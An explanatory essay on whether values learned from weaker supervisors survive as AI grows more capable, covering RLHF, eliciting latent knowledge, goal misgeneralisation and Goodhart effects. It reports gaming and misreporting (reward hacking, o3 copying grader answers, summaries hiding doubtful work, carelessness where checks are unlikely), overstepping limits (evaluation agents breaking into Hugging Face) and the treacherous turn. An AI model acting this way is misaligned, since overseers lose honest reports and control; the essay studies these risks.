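# Can values learned from a weaker supervisor hold when an AI becomes more capable than the supervisor?

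## What does it mean to learn values from a weaker supervisor?

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, shape how these models behave largely by judging their outputs. A supervisor, either a person or another model standing in for people, marks some outputs as good and others as bad, and training makes outputs like the good ones more likely. For most of the history of machine learning, the supervisor was better at the task than the machine. For example, a person who labels photographs of cats already knows what a cat looks like. A weak supervisor is a person or model that trains a more capable model, called the strong model, but judges some of its outputs wrongly or cannot judge them at all. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) describes humans as weak supervisors of future systems, which might write millions of lines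 of code that even experts could hardly follow.

Alignment usually means the effort to make an AI system do what people intend, and superalignment means the same effort when the system is more capable than they are. In the newspaper explainer *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?*, Singh attributes the difficulty to evaluation, because supervisors may no longer be able to tell whether an action is safe or notice that the system has departed from their intentions. The outcome then depends on what the model does when nobody can correct it.

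For example, a software company might employ one reviewer, who can reliably tell whether a patch (a change of twenty or thirty lines to an existing program) does what the user asked for. The company trains a model on her judgements. Later it has the model write whole systems, each a few hundred thousand lines long, which she will never read in full.

### How judgements become behaviour

Training starts with pretraining, which doesn't involve the supervisor. The model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, and by the end it can write code of every quality. Training on the supervisor's judgements then selects among the things the model can already do.

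The simplest way for the model to learn from her is by demonstration. She writes good patches, and training adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) so that it is more likely to produce her patch when given the same request. This works, but she can only demonstrate patches that she is able to write.

Judging is easier than writing, so developers also collect comparisons. The model produces two patches for one request and she picks the better one. A few thousand such choices are affordable, while the later stages of training need a verdict on far more patches than she could ever look at. The developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict her choices. It takes a request and a patch and returns a single number. The usual way to connect these numbers to her choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, in which r(A) is the score of patch A:

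P(she prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5, and the formula gives a probability of about 82 per cent that she prefers A. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to maximize the combined probability it assigns to the choices she actually made. The procedure doesn't measure whether a patch works, so if she chooses a faulty patch because it looks correct, that choice affects the fit as much as choosing one that works.

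Then comes reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The model writes a patch, the reward model scores it, and training makes high-scoring patches more probable. Developers commonly maximise something like this:

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is the request, y is the patch, π is the model in training, and π₀ is the same model before reinforcement learning began. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and β sets how strongly training penalizes that difference. The penalty is needed because the reward model's scores can be trusted only for patches similar to those the reviewer compared. The whole process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. When a computer can check the answer, developers can drop the reward model and reward the result directly, for instance by running automatic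 tests on the code.

Training on written principles is a newer practice. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes how it works. An evaluator, usually an AI, checks the model's actions against a preference model, or against a "spec" or "constitution", which are documents on how the model should behave. Training then rewards the actions that conform. He also describes a different approach, which works through the text a model learns from. Developers write training material that encourages good conduct, or steer the model towards the better-behaved part of what it absorbed in pretraining. He thinks rewarding conformity is effective on average but brittle, because it depends on which situations the oversight covered. Dispositions learned from text, in his view, can weaken under heavy further training on very hard objectives, and the model's good-sounding reasoning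 then shifts to suit the goal.

Even with a constitution, a supervisor, whether a person or a model, still has to decide whether a particular patch satisfies "be honest about what you have not tested", and that supervisor can be wrong.

### What "values" means

Here, a model's values are its dispositions to choose, meaning what it tends to do across situations when it has several options. For example, a model values honest reporting in this sense if it reports failing tests in job after job, including jobs where hiding them would have earned a better score. "Values" implies more than this in ordinary speech, but nothing below depends on whether the model feels anything about honesty.

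A model has some disposition towards requests that nobody has yet made, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. The reviewer judges the model's responses to a few thousand requests, but she cares about how it would respond to all the others.

Pachocki makes a related distinction between goal alignment, which is whether a model tries to accomplish the goal it is given, and value alignment. He defines value alignment as the ability to hold high-level principles and generalise from them, so that the model acts reasonably when its instructions conflict or its surroundings are unfamiliar. By that definition, a model that behaves well only in the situations it trained on does not have the values.

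### Three rules that fit the same training data

Suppose a user reports that an invoicing program drops the last day of each month. The model writes a twelve-line patch that passes the visible tests (the automatic checks that come with the task and that the model can read), and the reviewer approves it. At least three different rules would have led the model to write this patch.

One rule the model could learn is "do what the user meant", the intended rule that the reviewer hopes to teach. Another is "look right to this reviewer", a copying rule that tells the model to do whatever this supervisor would approve, mistakes included. A third is "pass the visible tests", which replaces the thing wanted with a proxy, a measurable stand-in. On short patches with decent tests, the three rules agree, because the reviewer approves only patches that work, and patches that work pass the tests. These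 rules describe a model's dispositions and need not be written inside it as sentences. A real model may have a mixture of them.

Suppose the same model writes a payroll system. Under the intended rule, it handles leap years even though no test covers them, and it reports the one module it is unsure about. Under the copying rule, it takes great care over the files the reviewer is likely to open and writes a confident summary that doesn't mention the doubtful module. Under the test-passing rule, the code may detect the test inputs and return the expected answers, but do something else with real salaries.

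These rival rules are plausible. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that leading models from both Anthropic and OpenAI engage in reward hacking, which means exploiting loopholes in whatever measure training rewards. It also quotes Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety organisation Redwood Research, who says that reinforcement learning "incentivizes not pointing out issues in your own work, because it would get penalized". This is what the copying rule produces when a reviewer marks down a patch because its author admits a doubt.

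### The competence gap and the distribution gap

The move from patches to payroll systems creates two problems at once, and discussions of the subject often conflate them. The competence gap is that the reviewer can no longer judge the output. The distribution gap is that the situation did not occur in training. In statistics, "distribution" refers to the range of cases from which the training data come. A case is in distribution if it is of a familiar kind and out of distribution if it differs in kind.

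Each gap can occur without the other. Mathematics offers a nearly pure example of a competence gap. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems in specialised fields, and OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness there is hard to establish without expert review. A model trained on proofs is doing familiar work when it writes another, but a grader from outside the field may be unable to tell which of two fluent arguments fails. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, points out that checking proofs written in ordinary language is extremely laborious even for people with the right training. The reviewer would face this gap when checking a twenty-line patch to an encryption routine with a flaw that only a cryptographer would spot.

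An incident from July 2026 shows the distribution gap. The evaluation group METR reported that August that OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pachocki writes that the agents kept to one boundary, against social engineering (manipulating people to get access), but took other out-of-scope actions that went against the spirit of what they had learned in other settings. Anyone who saw the plan could have marked it wrong, because it takes no special expertise to see that an agent taking a test should not break into another company's computers. Pachocki uses the case to illustrate how strongly this kind of training relies on the situations that oversight covered. In the reviewer example, suppose the model is fixing a bug and comes across a colleague's password in a log file. Whether to use it is an easy question, but it never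 came up in the training patches.

The payroll system has both gaps. She cannot read it, and none of the patches involved a decision like who in a company may see whose salary.

The two gaps need different remedies. If only the distribution gap exists, the company can show the reviewer the password case and train on her verdict, and the main difficulty is thinking of enough cases in advance. If only the competence gap exists, more verdicts from the same reviewer will repeat the same mistakes. The company then needs a better judge or scalable oversight, meaning methods that help a supervisor judge work too hard for it to judge unaided. Failing that, it has to hope for weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model trained on a weak supervisor's labels performs better than that supervisor. If both gaps exist, showing the reviewer new cases no longer fixes the distribution gap, because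 she will label some of them wrongly.

### The position in late 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from a model it had not released. They form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. OpenAI warned that some of the results without a formal proof might have problems, in documentation quoted in Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*.

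OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722, because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). By 10 October, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer had counted another fourteen that needed repair, which they called normal for frontier research (*On mass-produced math*, 2026).

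About 42 per cent of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. This is very useful to a weak supervisor because the check isn't affected by fatigue or by how impressive a proof looks. But Lean confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement. A person must still confirm that the formal statement matches the problem mathematicians had in mind. Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet done this for the collection, though the formal statement of the most striking result, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, is nine lines long and leaves little room for a mismatch. Similarly, work can pass the reviewer's tests without doing what the user meant, so somebody still has to compare the two.

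The sorting was still going on in late November. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the work to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. The mathematicians it cites thought that understanding all the material could take months or years.

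None of this is evidence of bad values, because a model that is trying its best can still make a sign error. Experts caught the first serious error within a day, so the wide competence gap between the model and its supervisors in mathematics is, for now, partly a shortage of expert hours.

A month before the release, on 6 September, Pachocki wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He also says that GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model, is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. He worries about generalisation, because as models grow more capable they work with higher-level concepts, in settings less and less like their training, and there is no satisfactory theory of what they will do there. OpenAI has mainly found out by reading a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons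 before it acts, but he reports that the company can rely on this less and less.

Other researchers are less worried. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he thinks current strategies will be enough, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, says that models across the industry become more aligned with each iteration. But Transformer also quotes him conceding in January 2026 that the field was still doing alignment "on easy mode", because the models were not really superhuman yet. By October, that description of the models was badly out of date in mathematics. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher at the Astera Institute, told Transformer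 that good behaviour in a chatbot is "very little evidence" about a far more independent and much more capable system. The mostly good behaviour of today's models doesn't weaken his argument, because nearly all of it took place where somebody was competent to judge it.

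## Do the supervisor's judgements settle what the model learns?

Suppose the reviewer judges 1,000 patches and gets 40 wrong. Whether her labels favour the intended rule or the copying rule depends on what those 40 patches have in common.

### Systematic and random errors

Suppose all 40 mistakes come from one gap in her knowledge. A library function for reading dates returns an empty value when the date is malformed. She doesn't know this, so she approves every patch that uses the function but doesn't check for an empty value. Her errors are then systematic, meaning that something in the patch predicts them. The copying rule ("approve what works, plus anything that uses this function unchecked") agrees with all 1,000 labels, while the intended rule agrees with 960. Training rewards agreement with the labels, so it favours the copying rule.

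Now suppose she makes 40 mistakes because she is tired and sometimes clicks the wrong button. Nothing in a patch predicts these errors, so the best prediction of her verdict is the correct one. Both rules then agree with 960 labels, and copying has no advantage. A large network could still memorise the 40 mistakes, but that wouldn't help it predict her verdict on a new patch.

A preference for simple rules might rescue the intended rule from systematic errors, if the learner accepts a worse fit in exchange for a simpler rule. To reproduce all 1,000 labels, the intended rule needs a list of the 40 exceptions, and picking out one such list from all the possible ones takes

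log₂ C(1000, 40) ≈ 238 bits

which is about thirty characters of plain text. A learner that minimises the combined length of its rule and its exceptions will therefore copy her whenever it can describe the blind spot in fewer than 238 bits. With 100,000 patches and the same error rate, the list grows to about 24,000 bits, while the description of the blind spot stays the same length. More labels from the same reviewer make the problem worse.

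Neural networks tend to fit simpler functions earlier in training, according to work cited by Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*. They argue that this tendency can correct some of a supervisor's errors and entrench others. They give sycophancy as an example of an entrenched error, because telling people what they want to hear is a simple habit that earns approval in a great many cases.

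Real reviewers make both random and systematic mistakes, and which kind a mistake is depends partly on the learner. If a reviewer is careless mainly with long patches that have reassuring comments, a strong model may find a pattern in her mistakes that a weaker one misses. Theorems about when a strong model corrects its supervisor depend heavily on whether the supervisor's mistakes are random or systematic.

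### Eliciting latent knowledge

Even if the reviewer made no mistakes on the 1,000 patches, the labels would not settle which rule the model learns, because both rules would fit every label. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), the best-known treatment of this problem, describes an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Part of the AI, the predictor, takes a plan of action and forecasts what the vault's camera will show. People choose plans whose forecast video looks good, but some of those plans tamper with the camera so that it shows a diamond that is no longer there.

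The predictor must represent the tampering somehow to forecast the video correctly. So the developers add a reporter, a second output that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They can train it only on plans simple enough for people to be sure what happened, and they hope it will answer honestly about the others.

At least two reporters would pass this training. The direct translator converts the predictor's picture of the world into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, the translator might answer by looking up where the diamond is. The human simulator answers with what a person would conclude from the plan and the forecast video alone. The two agree on simple plans, but when a plan fools the camera, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes". If the people labelling the training cases make any mistake,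 the simulator fits the labels better because it reproduces the mistake. If they make none, the two reporters have identical training loss (the error that training tries to reduce), so the training data can't be used to tell them apart.

Training could penalise some property that only the simulator has. Slow computation isn't a reliable choice, because translating from a huge, detailed model of the world may take longer than imitating a person's reasoning. A subtler proposal is to penalise an odd pattern in the simulator's probabilities. Suppose that reading one memory location repeatedly leads to a corrupted camera 49 per cent of the time and a successful defence of the diamond 1 per cent of the time, and that the predictor has learned this but people haven't. The translator reports those two figures. The simulator reasons like a person who is told that the diamond will look safe half the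 time but has no idea why. It therefore gives a 25 per cent chance of tampering, a 25 per cent chance that the diamond is safe, and only a 0.5 per cent chance of both. If the two events were independent, the chance of both would be about 6 per cent. But a reporter could avoid the penalty by learning to simulate the person and then adjust its answers to hide the pattern.

Other proposals have had similar problems. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A simulator could earn this reward by using that state as a source of random numbers to pick among stories consistent with the video.

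These counterexamples show that a method can fail, but not that it usually will. Christiano and colleagues look for methods that work even in the worst case. They found it plausible at first sight that ordinary training would produce the translator, since the predictor already models what is going on. If they had to act at short notice, they would train many different reporters and treat a plan as dangerous if even one reported tampering.

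Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned the argument into theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They count an answer as honest if the agent itself considers it the most probable, given what it can observe. They call an agent robustly capable if it acts optimally under every change of circumstances. They prove that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every agent that is robustly capable at earning the evaluator's approval simulates the evaluator instead of being honest. In the code-review example, the rule that simulates the evaluator has 1,000 matches, so it beats the honest rule, which has 960.

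Another of their theorems covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. In their example, which is close to the reviewer's job, an engineer labels ordinary code correctly every time but would miss the flaws in code written to deceive her. Training that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may then produce the simulator. However, real training is never indifferent in this sense, because every network and training method makes some functions easier to learn than others. The theorem shows that the feedback alone can't guarantee a good outcome, but it doesn't establish how likely the bad one is.

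### Can the model work out how she errs?

A model that knew about the reviewer's blind spot could discount her approvals of patches that use the date function. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that observing someone's behaviour isn't enough to identify such a blind spot.

They describe a person with three objects. The reward function R says what she wants, and the policy π says what she does in every situation. The planner p is whatever turns her wants into actions, including all her biases, so p(R) = π. An observer sees only π and has to recover both p and R. But every R is compatible with every π, because there is always some planner that leads from one to the other. Here are five explanations of the same 1,000 verdicts, where p_g is a planner that always takes the most rewarding action available:

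| What she wants | How that leads to her verdicts | Planner and reward |
|---|---|---|
| Working code | Sensibly, with a blind spot for one function | (p, R) |
| Exactly the verdicts she gives | Perfectly | (p_g, R_π) |
| Nothing at all | By fixed habit | (p_π, 0) |
| The opposite of every verdict she gives | By always choosing what she wants least | (−p_g, −R_π) |
| Broken code | By sensibly pursuing the reverse of what she wants | (−p, −R) |

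Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that the top row isn't the simplest explanation, though most people would pick it immediately and would probably give simplicity as their reason. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any program that produces a planner and a reward can be turned into a program for the policy by adding one short step that applies the planner to the reward. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The three middle rows each add only a line or two to the policy, so they are close to this minimum. The bottom row is about as long as the top one because it differs only by two minus signs.

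The top row is probably longer than the middle three because it has to include the size and shape of every bias. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for something. A sensible account of a buyer would have to include how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They present the claim that the top row is longer as a conjecture, with supporting arguments. The rest of their argument holds for any reasonable choice of programming language, even if the observer already knows what the supervisor would do in every situation, so collecting more of her verdicts doesn't help.

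The second row of the table is the copying rule in different notation, because it treats everything she does, including her mistakes, as what she wants. To rule it out, the observer needs assumptions about what people tend to want or how they tend to go wrong, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. They see "no reason for despair", because people judge each other's mistakes all the time and often agree, so people must already share such assumptions.

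### What training picks when two goals fit

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer is an idealisation that starts with only behaviour and a preference for short programs. Real training has its own biases towards some solutions over others, and the classic demonstration uses a video game. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental examples of goal misgeneralisation, in which a model stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one.

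In the game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers then moved it to random places. The agent still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

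The researchers also tested whether the agent was heading for the end wall. When they made the wall permeable, the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. Yet its critic, the component that estimates how much reward is still to come, gave the highest values to positions just before the wall. The critic and the component that chooses actions had learned different proxies for the coin.

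This experiment had no weak supervisor. The reward was correct on every training level, and an agent could earn all of it either by getting the coin or by going right. Langosco and colleagues suggest that training tends to produce whichever goal is easier to learn. In a maze version, they rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, although there was nothing in the training data to favour colour over shape.

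In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. Mazes required more variation. When Langosco and colleagues scattered the cheese, which was the goal, around the top right corner, the agent kept using the corner as a proxy for the cheese until the scattered area was quite large. More recent work, such as *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), looks for better ways to choose the training levels.

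This remedy would help the software company with some proxies. If the model has learned to pass the visible tests, the company can add patches that pass the tests but don't work, and the reviewer can reject them. But the company can't separate the intended rule from the copying rule this way. The two rules disagree only on patches the reviewer misjudges, and there her label always matches the copying rule. CoinRun's designers always knew where the coin was, so they didn't have this problem.

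Language models show the same split. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes 79 models that learned to turn statements into questions. In all the training sentences, such as "The dog is hungry", moving the first auxiliary verb to the front gives the same result as moving the main clause's auxiliary verb. All 79 models reached perfect accuracy on these sentences. They were then tested on sentences where the two rules give different results, such as "The dog that has eaten is hungry". The models fell into separate groups, one with high accuracy and another that moved the first auxiliary and scored low. Training accuracy gave no indication of which group a model would fall into. The task doesn't involve values, but it clearly shows that the same labels can teach different rules.

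### How much does pretraining supply?

The most important reply is that no chatbot learns only from the reviewer's labels. Before it sees them, the model has read millions of bug reports, code reviews and complaints about colleagues who approved something they shouldn't have. It already has the concept of code that works, and probably a fair idea of how reviewers go wrong. A few labels might then be enough to teach it the intended rule, because they would only have to point to a concept it already has. On this view, pretraining supplies the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann found missing.

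Good evidence supports part of this. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) trains a model without a supervisor. Its method searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another, then trains the model on them. The results matched or exceeded those of human supervision on various tasks, including training a general-purpose assistant.

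But the same reading also gives the model a concept of what a hurried reviewer would approve. Pretraining makes both rules easy to learn, and which one the model learns from the labels may depend on which is more salient, meaning more prominent in its internal representation. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They took political statements whose truth ratings and political leanings were uncorrelated, and asked Llama 3.1 8B to sort them by accuracy. Most of the methods they tried sorted the statements by political leaning instead. They also trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity, using easy questions about which of two numbers is larger, hoping it would carry over to harder problems. This classifier also did worse when they added a distracting feature, such as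 a character in the prompt who agreed with one of the answers. Combining the approaches helped only partly.

Llama 3.1 8B was a small model even in 2024, and the researchers had it answer without reasoning first. Truth may well be more salient in the models of late 2026. The result still counts against the assumption that a model will learn the concept its supervisor has in mind.

What a model gets from pretraining can also vary from one point in the process to the next. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) applied the same further training on insecure code to copies of a model saved at different points in its pretraining. Some copies became measurably more misaligned in their answers to unrelated questions, and others became slightly safer.

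Systematically bad labels can also override a model's existing good behaviour. Harris and colleagues started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B that gave even-handed answers to 82.0 per cent of paired political questions. They trained it on articles that each had a progressive or a conservative slant, and the figure fell to 49.8 per cent. They then repeated the training, changing only the prompts, which now stated the slant of the article that followed. When asked for unbiased answers, this model was even-handed 64.8 per cent of the time, so it kept almost half of the even-handedness that the other model had lost. The grader was an AI model from the same family as the one that wrote the articles, and the researchers treat the figures only as evidence of the direction of the effects.

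Their other experiment comes closer to the reviewer's case. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was right. When the user was wrong, the model earned 1 point for saying so and s points for agreeing, where s measured how suggestible the evaluator was and ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. If s is spread evenly over that range, agreeing with a wrong answer earns as many points on average as correcting it. Ordinary training on this reward left the model accepting 47.9 per cent of wrong answers, against 47.4 per cent before. When the training prompts stated how suggestible the evaluator was, and the test prompts described an evaluator who wasn't suggestible at all, the average fell to 21.6 per cent, although the habit of agreeing persisted in three of the nine training runs.

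The descriptions had to be accurate. When Harris and colleagues shuffled them between examples, the benefit disappeared in both experiments. They could write accurate descriptions because they had designed the faults themselves. The software company could write one for the date function only after somebody noticed that the reviewer gets it wrong.

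## Why might a principle that works at one capability level fail at a higher one?

While a model is weak, it may not matter which rule it has learned. A model that has learned to please its reviewer, but can do so only by writing patches that work, will write patches that work. Garrabrant (2018), in *Robustness to Scale*, asks AI designers to check whether a design's safety relies on the system being too weak to cause trouble. If it doesn't, the design is robust to scaling up. One way to check is to imagine that the system fully maximised whatever it is optimising for. The goal "pass the visible tests" does badly on this check, because a program that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers gets a perfect score.

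Garrabrant also describes robustness to relative scale, which matters when one part of a system improves faster than another. If one part suggests plans and another checks them for problems, a much stronger suggester may find plans that exploit the checker's weaknesses. The software company takes this risk whenever it upgrades the model and keeps the same reviewer. Garrabrant accepts that developers may have to rely on designs that are not very robust, if they are careful not to push those designs too far.

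Arbital's *Context disaster*, an entry in an online reference work written largely by the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes the resulting failure. In a context disaster, a system is beneficial while it is weak and becomes harmful because it gains capability. Drawing balls from one barrel gives statistical guarantees about the next balls from that barrel, but none about a different barrel. This alone is a poor reason to worry, since people generalise successfully from one situation to another all the time. The argument therefore needs specific reasons to expect a difference between the weak system and the strong one. It can be put in five premises:

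1. Training gives the model a disposition that matches the intended rule on the cases the supervisor judged, but perhaps not on others.
2. Part of this match is due to the model's limits, meaning things it cannot do, find or notice.
3. A more capable model has fewer of these limits.
4. Without them, the model faces choices where its disposition and the intended rule disagree, and it follows its disposition.
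5. Nobody corrects the model before serious harm is done.

If all five hold, a model can behave well at one capability level and badly at the next without any change in its values. But if the model learned the intended rule, more capability helps it follow that rule better. The "sharp left turn" hypothesis makes the further claim that capabilities carry over to new situations better than values do, but the argument here doesn't require that.

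### New options become available

Arbital illustrates the problem with a simple story about an AI trained to make people smile. At first, it can only do this by performing its tasks well. Later, it gains control of some robots and discovers that it can tickle people, but the programmers stop this. Later still, it realises that heroin would produce far more of what it counts as happiness. The AI's goal stays the same throughout, but it finds more ways to achieve it as it becomes more capable.

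More formally, let V measure what people actually want, with zero set at the result of never running the system, and let U be what the system maximises. The system first chooses from a small set of policies, Π₁, and later from a larger set, Π₂. The problem occurs when

V(the policy in Π₁ with the highest U) > 0, but V(the policy in Π₂ with the highest U) < 0.

In the code-review example, the model might at first be able to edit only the file that contains the bug, so it has to fix the bug to pass the visible tests. The company then gives it a command line so that it can work on larger jobs, which also lets it edit the test files. If its rule was always "pass the visible tests", it can now follow that rule more easily by changing the tests and leaving the bug in place.

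OpenAI's o3 model did something similar in an experiment from Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026). The task was to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps if done honestly. In one run, o3 listed the contents of the task folder, found a file of precomputed answers meant for the grader, and copied them out in two steps. When Thaman removed that folder, o3 solved the task honestly. An evaluator who saw only the second version would have had no reason to suspect that o3 would cheat.

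A model can also take some time to find an option that is already available. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), AI agents kept their memories across series of text games that contained an exploit. They often needed several games to discover the exploit, but after using it once, they almost always used it again. A test that ended after the first few games would have made these agents look honest.

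### The model searches harder for a high score

Even with the same options, a more capable model may be better at finding the highest-scoring one. Goodhart's law is the usual warning about this: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." But the harm from a more effective search depends on what kind of errors the measure has.

Suppose each patch has a true value V, which is how well it does what the user meant. The reviewer gives it a score U = V + X, where X is her error. Let V and X be independent, each with a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The model writes n patches and submits the one with the highest score.

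The largest of 10 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, and the largest of 1,000 averages 3.24. The scores are more spread out than this because they add two such quantities, so the winning score averages √2 times as much, or 2.18 and 4.58. To find how much of that is real value, use a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give in a more general form:

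E[V | U = u] = u · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)) = u / 2

On average, half of any patch's score is real value and half is error. The highest-scoring of 10 patches therefore has an expected true value of about 1.09, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 about 2.29. The score exceeds the true value by the same amount on average, so it becomes more misleading as the company searches through more patches. But the chosen patch also gets better, so the company gains from a larger search even though half of its measure is noise.

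Now suppose the reviewer's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are rare, but much more common than under a bell curve. The table compares normal errors with heavy-tailed errors that follow Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom. V is still normal.

| Score | Expected true value with normal errors | Expected true value with heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
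| 5 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.04 |

If the errors are normally distributed, a patch practically never scores above 20. With heavy-tailed errors, about one patch in 7,000 does, and nearly all of these are ordinary patches with one enormous error. For example, a patch might happen to trigger a bug in the scoring program. The harder the model searches, the more likely it is to submit such a patch.

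Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, then as the required score rises, the expected true value falls back to the average over all options, so the search does no better than picking a patch at random. They also show that the usual safeguard, a KL penalty for moving away from the original model, can fail in this case. A model can get an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL penalty by behaving exactly as before nearly all the time and very occasionally producing an output with an enormous score. But if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty makes the expected true value grow without limit.

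Harder search alone therefore doesn't make a proxy fail. Failure also depends on how heavy-tailed the error is and whether the error is related to the true value. For example, Kwa and colleagues describe a judge who is exactly right about very good and very bad options but unreliable about ordinary ones. The errors aren't heavy-tailed, but the highest scores go almost entirely to ordinary options that the judge overrated, so harder search can't find anything better than the upper end of the ordinary range.

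Kwa and colleagues tested two small open reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for high-scoring strings of text and found none extreme enough to cause the catastrophe. This is mildly reassuring, but they caution that they searched only a tiny part of the possible text and that real errors are probably not independent of value.

### Early experiments on search and capability

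Gao and colleagues measured the effect of harder search in 2022. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so a large reward model with 6 billion parameters played the human and supplied the "gold" scores. They trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, then optimised language models against the smaller ones. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. For best-of-n search, it followed

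R(d) = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β. They worked out this formula using searches of up to 1,000 samples, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000.

Independent normal errors can't explain the fall, because true value would then always rise with the score. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and value are connected, so that outputs that exploit the reward model also tend to be bad in themselves. Larger reward models and more training comparisons gave better gold scores. But when Gao and colleagues replaced a 1.2-billion-parameter language model with a 6-billion-parameter one, the gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between the two scores was about the same. If a stronger model always exploited a weak judge more, the gap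 should have widened. However, they compared only two sizes, both tiny by current standards.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) used nine faulty reward functions to train agents of many sizes in simulations of traffic, a COVID response and blood-glucose control, and in an Atari game. Five of the reward functions led to worse true performance, and with four of those five, the agents' behaviour changed abruptly at some level of capability.

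In one traffic simulation, the aim was short journeys, but the reward measured the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks let a car merge onto the highway, which slowed the others slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. This left its passengers stuck but raised the average speed, because far more cars were already on the highway. Someone who had watched only the smaller networks would have seen sensible driving and no sign that larger ones would block the merging car. But four of the nine faulty rewards tested did not cause this kind of harm. One rewarded the pilot in an Atari game for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and more capable agents mostly flew better and earned more points in the game itself.

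### The model can tell when someone will check its work

Suppose a company can't review all of a model's work, so a reviewer checks a sample. At first the model can't predict which jobs she will check, and it does all of them carefully. A later version can tell from the wording of a request, or from the folder names, that she will never open a particular file. If it has learned to do what she would approve, it has little reason to be careful with that file, and any carelessness there won't show up in her sample.

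This can happen without a long-term plan. Arbital describes a more extreme version, the treacherous turn, in which the system detects that its goals differ from its programmers' and predicts that they will change those goals if they find out, so it behaves well until nobody can stop it.

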